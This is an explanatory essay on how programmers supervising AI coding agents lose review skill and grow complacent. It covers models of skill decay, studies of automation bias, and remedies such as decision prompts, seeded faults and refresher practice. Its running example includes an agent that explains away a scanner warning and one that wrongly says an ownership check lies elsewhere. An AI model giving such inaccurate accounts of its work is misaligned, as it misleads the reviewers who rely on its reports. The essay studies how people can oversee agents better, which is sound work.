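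People monitoring an automated system can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour if very little happens on the display. Engineers add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as they can press an approval button without checking what they are approving. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, it is unclear on what basis a person should overrule it.

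Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. People at the time also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary, applies this concern to AI and argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed. In this story, Samir belongs to the generation after them.

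Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and presents no data of her own. She also concedes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Most code review can wait an hour, so her argument probably applies better to a programmer repairing a failed payment system at night than to Ines reviewing the code in her queue.

### Two models of the long run

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models much of the loop with equations. In the model, a person with skill *s*, between 0 and 1, delegates a share *d* of their tasks to an AI with skill *a*.

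*rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − f × d × s]*

*rate of change of d = k × d(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]*

In the first equation, skill grows as people practice on the tasks they keep and fades as they delegate others, with *f* setting how strongly it fades. In the second, (1 − s)² and (1 − a)² measure how far the person and the AI fall short of perfect work. People delegate more when the AI falls less short than they do, and *k* sets how quickly they adjust. The factors s(1 − s) and d(1 − d) keep *s* and *d* between 0 and 1.

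If people always delegated the same share of their tasks, their skill would settle at a single level. If they adjust that share according to their results, they drift towards either doing everything themselves with perfect skill or delegating everything and having no skill left. Small differences at the start can decide which. With *a* = 0.5 and *f* = 2, someone exactly as skilled as the AI drifts towards the low-skill extreme if they delegate more than a third of their tasks. With *a* = 0.8, that threshold falls to about 11%.

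With a better AI, more people therefore end up in the low-skill state, but being in it harms their work less. In the long run, their work falls short of perfect by (1 − *a*)², which is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 and 0.0025 when *a* is 0.95.

These results depend on strong assumptions: that practice alone eventually makes everyone perfect, that delegated work teaches nothing, and that people can accurately compare their own results with the AI's. Huang and Vishnoi relaxed some of these and still found two outcomes. When people learn from the AI's output, those in the low-skill state keep some skill, and when people overrate the AI, more of them end up in that state. But the model assumes that weaker people delegate more, so it can't be evidence that they do. It also leaves out human review, since the quality of delegated work depends only on the AI.

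Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model intelligence in general. Their variables are fluid intelligence *X* (reasoning about new problems), crystallized intelligence *Y* (knowledge and skills from experience) and machine capability *Z*. In simplified notation, the equations are

*rate of change of X = m₁ + (b₁ + w₁H)X + (c₁ + v₁H)Y*

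*rate of change of Y = m₂ + (b₂ + w₂H)Y + (c₂ + v₂H)X*

*ε × rate of change of Z = Z(1 − Z/Zmax)*

The *m*, *b* and *c* terms describe how the two abilities change without AI, including how each supports the other. The *w* and *v* terms describe AI's effects, which can be helpful or harmful. *H* rises from 0 towards 1 as machine capability grows relative to a combined human score. Because ε is very small, machine capability quickly reaches its ceiling, *Zmax*, which depends partly on human abilities.

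The model can produce decline or improvement, depending on its values. In one case, AI directly reduces reasoning ability but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. Measuring each effect relative to its normal coefficient, both abilities fall if the help is weaker than the harm. If the help is between 1 and 1.89 times as strong as the harm, knowledge rises while reasoning falls, and beyond 1.89 both rise. If AI instead weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge severely enough, people's abilities have no stable level once machine capability passes a certain point. Other values produce cycles lasting 31.5 years.

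Jolakoski and colleagues chose the strength of AI's effects by hand, because they knew of no multi-year record from which to estimate it. The model therefore shows which kinds of decline are mathematically possible, but not which one to expect. It has no variable for reliance, checking or programming skill, so it is less useful for understanding Ines's case than Huang and Vishnoi's simpler model.

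*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows why people might stay in such a loop even if they foresee a harmful loss of skill. Economists have reason to expect these people to stop using the AI, but that reasoning can fail when resisting a quick result takes self-control. In the paper's model of junior researchers, AI can discourage even people who don't use it from building skills, though under some conditions it encourages them to. Programmers may also keep using AI because they don't foresee the loss, which is hard to predict if they can't see it happening.

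### Why losing a skill may not matter

Programmers have already lost one important skill without disaster. Early programmers often wrote assembly language, which spells out a processor's individual instructions. Compilers, which translate more readable languages into those instructions, made this skill rare. Most programmers now couldn't check a compiler's output and never need to. A few specialists still have the skill, and everyone else builds larger programs than they could have written in assembly.

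Other tools have a similar history. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. It also notes that Plato feared writing would damage human thought, but few people think it did. The paper leaves open whether generative AI will break this pattern.

By 2025, Microsoft, Meta and Google had announced that AI generated roughly a third of their new code, as Borg, Hewett and colleagues noted in *Echoes of AI* (2025). Developers in JetBrains' 2026 survey estimated that agents wrote nearly half of theirs. Macnamara and colleagues, who warn about skill decay, accept that human skill may be unnecessary where AI is nearly perfect. If agents become as dependable as compilers, programmers in the loop would be giving up work they no longer need to do. Preserving the old skill would then take time away from design or talking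 to customers.

### What supervision still needs

This is a good argument about some skills. A programmer who forgets the order of a function's arguments has probably lost nothing important, because the agent will get it right or the compiler will report an error.

The comparison is weaker for the skills that programmers use to supervise an agent. A compiler translates decisions that a programmer has already made, so it would translate the invoice query even if the ownership check were missing. An agent told to "let customers download their invoices" has to decide who may see which invoice. Someone has to recognise a bad decision, and that takes the knowledge Ines has lost. Compilers also have bugs, but their many users find most of them, and one fix helps everyone. An agent's mistake in one company's invoice system may never come up anywhere else.

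How much a lost skill matters depends on how often anyone needs it and what happens when it fails. At a fault rate of 2%, reading ordinary changes wasn't worth Ines's time even at her old skill, so her decline loses her no time there. But suppose that one in 100 changes to private records would cause a leak that takes 2,400 minutes to deal with. Reading one of these changes saves 14.4 minutes on average at her old skill and 9.6 at her new one. She should still read them, but each reading now saves 4.8 minutes less.

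Other checks might make up for that loss. If an AI reviewer caught 72% of faults, about the share the best agent caught in the test by Yang and colleagues, an initial fault rate of 5% would fall to 1.4%. Reading an ordinary change with her old skill would then save only 1.5 minutes, so Ines could reasonably leave such changes to the AI. But the remaining faults may be the hardest to catch, such as missing ownership checks, and an AI reviewer may overlook the same problems as the coding agent.

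Tests and proof checkers have a different limit. A test covers only the cases somebody thought of, which is why the faulty invoice query passed. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. If the specification requires that customers see only their own invoices, the checker will reject the faulty query no matter how rusty Ines has become. But if nobody writes that rule down, the query can pass. Better checks therefore reduce the need for people who can spot a missing condition in code, but increase the need for people who know which conditions to require. An AI could propose those conditions too, but someone would still have to judge whether they match what the company wants.

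### Taking over code written with AI

Lost skill would matter more if AI-assisted code were also harder for other people to work on. Borg and colleagues tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. First, 76 participants added a feature to a small Java recipe website, about half of them with AI. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to the other 75, who extended them without AI.

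People who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for people who inherited code written without AI. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and the confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Code quality was also similar, at 8.49 and 8.44 on a ten-point scale from CodeScene, a company where Borg works. Tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups. One analysis suggested slightly better quality when the original author was a habitual AI user.

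The trial found no sign of a large maintenance problem, but it could easily have missed a moderate one, because only a third of the people assigned to the second phase finished and their times varied greatly. The program was small, and the trial did not examine security. It took place in late 2024, before agents were common. Borg and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues of 806 GitHub projects, in which code became more complex and drew more automatic warnings after developers adopted Cursor.

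The result gives some reassurance that AI-assisted code doesn't feed the loop by becoming unreadable and driving reviewers away. It doesn't show whether the people who inherit the code will have the skill to work on it. The researchers suggest that their study may be one of the last to include many developers whom AI had not yet fundamentally affected, and they warn of "cognitive debt" if developers come to understand their code only superficially. The hand-over might go quite differently for people who had delegated their programming to AI for five years.

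## What reduces each problem

The company could make all four reviewers write down a verdict on the code before they read the agent's summary. This would probably help Ruth, who would have to assess the scanner's warning before she read the agent's explanation for dismissing it. Tomas would at least have to open the file, unless he got into the habit of typing "looks fine" without doing so. Ines and Samir would read the query, see nothing wrong with it and write that down. They need practice, and the rule gives them useful practice only if somebody tells them what they missed.

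### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A decision prompt, which researchers call a "cognitive forcing function", is a step that makes people think before they accept an easy answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. With a decision prompt, people had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

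When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% of the time with a prompt. The prompts raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%. People working without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the prompts undid less than half of the harm.

Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people did about as well with prompts (57%) as without them (56%). With prompts, they may have rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones. That would be acceptable for a query that fetches private records, where a wrong approval does far more harm than an unnecessary second look, but perhaps not for the colour of a button. Participants also found the prompted versions more complex, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

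People who form their own opinion first can still be swayed by the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave their own assessment, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's assessment, and it influenced them more under time pressure. They also moved towards it when it was worse than their own. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the pathologist.

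Programmers who use agents often see a plan before they see any code, and a prompt at that stage might catch a mistake when it is easier to fix. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts with 214 people on writing tasks in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Some had to identify hidden assumptions in the AI's plan, some had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, and others did both or neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not add to mental load, although participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. For the invoice feature, the equivalent prompt might be "What does this plan assume about who is asking for the invoice?" Nobody seems to have tested whether such prompts work for code.

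The main risk is that reviewers click through the prompt without thinking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text, and that a prompt combined with an impossible deadline may leave less time for the changes that matter most. Something similar happened when Sankaranarayanan made beginners explain the AI's code before using it. Of the explanations the grading model rejected, 62% just repeated the prompt or the names of variables. Without a grader, those answers would have been accepted. A company could limit the annoyance by using prompts only for changes that affect sensitive areas, such as payments or private records.

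### Letting people see the AI fail

The best-tested remedy for complacency is to let people experience the machine's failures in training. In the process-control experiment by Bahner and colleagues, one group saw the alarm system miss failures, while another was only told that failures might occur. The first group checked the system more afterwards and made fewer errors of omission than the second.

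They still followed wrong diagnoses as often as the other group. In the spacecraft simulation, by contrast, students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis were much less likely to follow another. People seem to become wary of the particular function they saw fail. A programmer who has watched an agent forget an ownership check may therefore still believe an agent that wrongly says the check is somewhere else, so training should include both kinds of error.

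Such training takes only a few prepared examples and an afternoon. Reichenbach and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail had a stronger effect than seeing it work. But these experiments covered short periods, and nobody knows whether the effect would last through months of good output from an agent. The training could also make people reject good work, as the sceptics in the emissions experiment did.

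A company could keep the experience fresh by seeding faults in the review queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Tomas would then have a reason to open files even in a good week. The seeded faults would also slowly show how his catch rate was changing. If the company treated eight or fewer catches out of 20 as a sign of decline, it would detect a fall in his catch rate from 60% to 40% about 60% of the time. If his rate were still 60%, it would raise a false alarm about 6% of the time.

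Seeded faults take up reviewers' time, and someone has to make sure none reach customers. They can also be irritating. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024), some programming students had to find three or four errors researchers had added to the AI's code. They rated their frustration at 73 out of 100, compared with 47 for students who received working code, and several said the errors confused them. Professionals might mind less, or they might resent being tested by their employer.

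Periodic manual work might also reduce complacency, because an occasional day without the agent would break up the kind of steady routine that made people miss failures in the 1993 flight simulation. But it would do little for Tomas if he came back to the same queue and deadlines. He might gain more from having fewer changes to review.

### Practising before the skill has gone

Refresher training helps people keep skills they rarely use, and doing the task itself seems to help most. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught engineering students to start up a simulated wastewater plant. A week later, some had a refresher of about half an hour, and a week after that everyone tried to start the plant without help. They ran three experiments with 80 students each. In one, the steps always came in the same order. In another, the last steps depended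 on the state of the plant, and in the third, students had to run two procedures at once. The table shows students' mistakes as a percentage of all possible mistakes.

| Refresher | Fixed order | Steps depend on conditions | Two procedures at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One attempt, as a test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Mental rehearsal and written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
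| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

The middle column is probably the closest to programming, where the right step usually depends on what the programmer finds. In that experiment, practice led to significantly fewer mistakes than the test. The test and the written exercises were barely better than doing nothing. But the practice group started the plant four times and the test group once, so the amount of practice may have mattered as much as the kind.

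These students had trained for two hours and were forgetting a new skill. Ines has years of experience, so she may need refreshers less often and would probably relearn faster. Frank and Kluge favour the interference theory of forgetting, in which people lose access to a skill rather than the skill itself. If that is right, a refresher has to make Ines retrieve the ownership check from memory, and reading about it in a security bulletin wouldn't be enough.

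Half an hour of practice a week takes up only a little over 1% of a 40-hour week. Deciding what to practise is harder, and aviation offers a useful example. The FAA's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the agency had seen more manual handling errors in its flight data and wanted pilots to practise both in training and on ordinary flights. The NBAA (2013), a business aviation association, reported that the alert recommended hand-flying in "low-workload conditions". Under a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), crews were to judge for themselves when manual flying was appropriate, according to Werfelman's *Maintaining Manual Skills* (2017).

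Programmers can also practise in quiet periods, for example by fixing a minor bug by hand on a slow afternoon and leaving the agent on during an outage. However, hand-flying mostly exercises the skill that Casner's pilots had largely kept. They had much more trouble with navigation, which a pilot practises only by also switching off the flight computer and working out where the aircraft is. Similarly, a programmer who types out code that an agent has designed is practising the wrong skill. Ines would get more from reviewing queries or designing access rules without help.

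There is also little evidence on whether the guidance worked. The FAA later prepared a survey to ask 324 respondents what operators had done in response to the 2017 alert, but searches have found no results from it. Europe's regulator, EASA, issued a revised bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), but its recommendations are still not mandatory. Most software companies have no equivalent of the simulator sessions that airlines can fall back on.

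Junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) deliberately kept doing some work without AI as practice. One with four months in the job used the same strategies as one with a year. The interviews didn't measure whether this preserved or improved their skills.

### Help that leaves the learner something to do

Samir needs an assistant that leaves him some of the practice. The longest trial of this idea lasted 12 weeks and involved more than 200 students from chess clubs. They all trained on the same app, which alerted them to critical positions without showing the move and gave feedback after they had played. Some of them, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, students with the button improved by 30% and students without it by 64%.

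Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made success feel less satisfying. Less practice probably explains only part of the gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, 24% fewer games would have cut it from 64% to about 49%. The rest seems to come from how they played. Most of the harm came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within a student's ability. Asking for help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference. The harm was no smaller for stronger players than for beginners, but it was smaller for students who had already been spending more hours on chess.

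Poulidis makes clear in *AI-Enabled Chess Training* that the two groups in this trial differed in what help they could get, as well as in who decided when they got it. Students without the button never saw the best move before they played. A button that gave only hints might have done much less damage, as the AI tutor did in the mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues. The trial shows that easy access to answers can hurt learning. It can't show who should control the help, although people usually summarize it as evidence that learners do better when the system decides when to help.

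Trials with programming students have been less encouraging. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques* compared seven ways of making students engage with the AI's code, such as putting shuffled lines in order, explaining the code, or predicting the value of a variable. The 82 students then programmed without AI. Those who had simply received the code scored 32%. Those who had answered questions about each step before seeing its code scored 58%, but with only about ten students per group, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

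The researchers then improved the two most promising techniques and had 42 more students try both, along with the ordinary version. The difference disappeared.

| Technique (second study) | Unaided score | Minutes with the AI's code |
|---|---|---|
| Code and explanation shown at once | 58% | 8 |
| Answer questions, then see each line | 55% | 14 |
| Predict values and explain the code | 64% | 21 |

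The differences in score were not statistically significant, but the differences in time were. This is hard to reconcile with Sankaranarayanan's result, where people who had to explain the AI's code were far better at repairing it. Explaining a program may help people mainly with that program. Sankaranarayanan tested people on code they had just explained, while these students had to complete different programs. If so, explanation prompts would be useful to someone who has to maintain the code later, but less useful as general training. The prompts can also be unpopular. At first, 72% of the people who had to explain their code found it annoying or an obstacle.

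Companies have built some of these ideas into their products. In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides users with questions, and Anthropic added a learning style to Claude Code, its coding agent, that leaves small pieces of the code for the user to write. Searches have found no trial of either mode that measured programmers' unaided skill. Users can also switch both modes off, and the chess students pressed the button more as the weeks went by, even though they knew they were relying on it too much.

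A tool still needs such a trial even if its users like it. In *HelpCoach* (2026), participants who tried a tool for guided help-seeking valued learning to use AI without "being spoonfed answers". But their scores on a questionnaire about how they managed their own learning changed no more than the comparison group's.

### Coding agents that teach

An agent could also teach programmers while they work. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes SHIELD, a system that runs alongside a coding agent. The coding agent records what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD compares the ideas involved with a map of what the programmer already knows. If an idea looks new to the programmer, SHIELD queues a question for them to answer at a convenient time. If they answer poorly, it gives a short lesson and later asks another question to check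 that the lesson worked.

To avoid the irritation that decision prompts cause, the design doesn't interrupt, ignores trivial changes, and adjusts to what each programmer knows. But people can ignore the queue, so it will probably be least useful to those with the most work waiting, such as Tomas. Mehra and colleagues have built a prototype that works with Claude Code and plan user studies, but they report none so far.

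SHIELD might suit Samir better than Ines. It can build its first map from code the programmer wrote by hand, assuming they understand everything in it. Ines's old queries are full of ownership checks, so SHIELD would count them as something she knows and wouldn't ask about them. It also draws its lessons from the agent's reasoning, which may contain nothing to start a lesson when the agent omits the ownership check. A system like this would need to ask occasionally about things the programmer used to know and things the agent left out.

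### What nobody has tried on programmers

Searches have found no trial, with students or professionals, that measured whether programmers miss fewer faults when they judge code before seeing the AI's opinion. They also found no trials of training programmers on an agent's failures, routinely seeding faults in code review, or scheduling work without AI to preserve skill. Explanation prompts and limits on help have been tested in programming trials, but only with students and recent graduates. For experienced developers, the case for all of these remedies rests on evidence from other people doing other tasks.

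### Why warnings do so little

Reminders to be careful are the easiest remedy to try, but they didn't stop Skitka's students or the pilots in the engine fire simulation from following a machine that was wrong. The training results above suggest that *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* goes a little too far in ruling out training as a way to prevent automation bias. They also show that experiencing a failure helps more than hearing about one.

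People have to act on a warning while dealing with everything else in their day. Tomas already knows that agents make mistakes, and another reminder doesn't shorten his queue or show him which of the twelve changes is dangerous. Ines is already careful, but telling her to "check the code thoroughly" doesn't help if she doesn't remember what to check for. Asking her to "find the line that stops one customer from seeing another's invoice" might help.

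Giving people a reason to care works somewhat better. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports one experiment in which people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice to only 7%, but it also made them more willing to override the AI, and their answers improved. A reviewer who shares the consequences of a leak may likewise check more, though this would be unfair to someone who has no time to check.

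### Why unaided tests help either way

A company can test its programmers' skills without first knowing whether people can sense their own decline. If Ines suspects that she is getting worse, she can use a test to measure how much and at what. A test may also be the only way she discovers a decline she hasn't noticed, because her everyday results include the agent's work.

Someone else has to plant faults in the test and score the results, because a day without the agent wouldn't show Ines what she had overlooked. Once she sees which faults she missed, the test also gives her a little practice and shows which skills the next refresher should cover. The same test would show what Samir still has to learn, and he could be taught it whether he had forgotten it or never known it.

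Some programmers may avoid such tests, as some avoided METR's second experiment. They would probably be more willing to take them if the scores went only to them and had no effect on their pay. The company would then learn less about its reviewers, but it could still publish the faults they most often missed.
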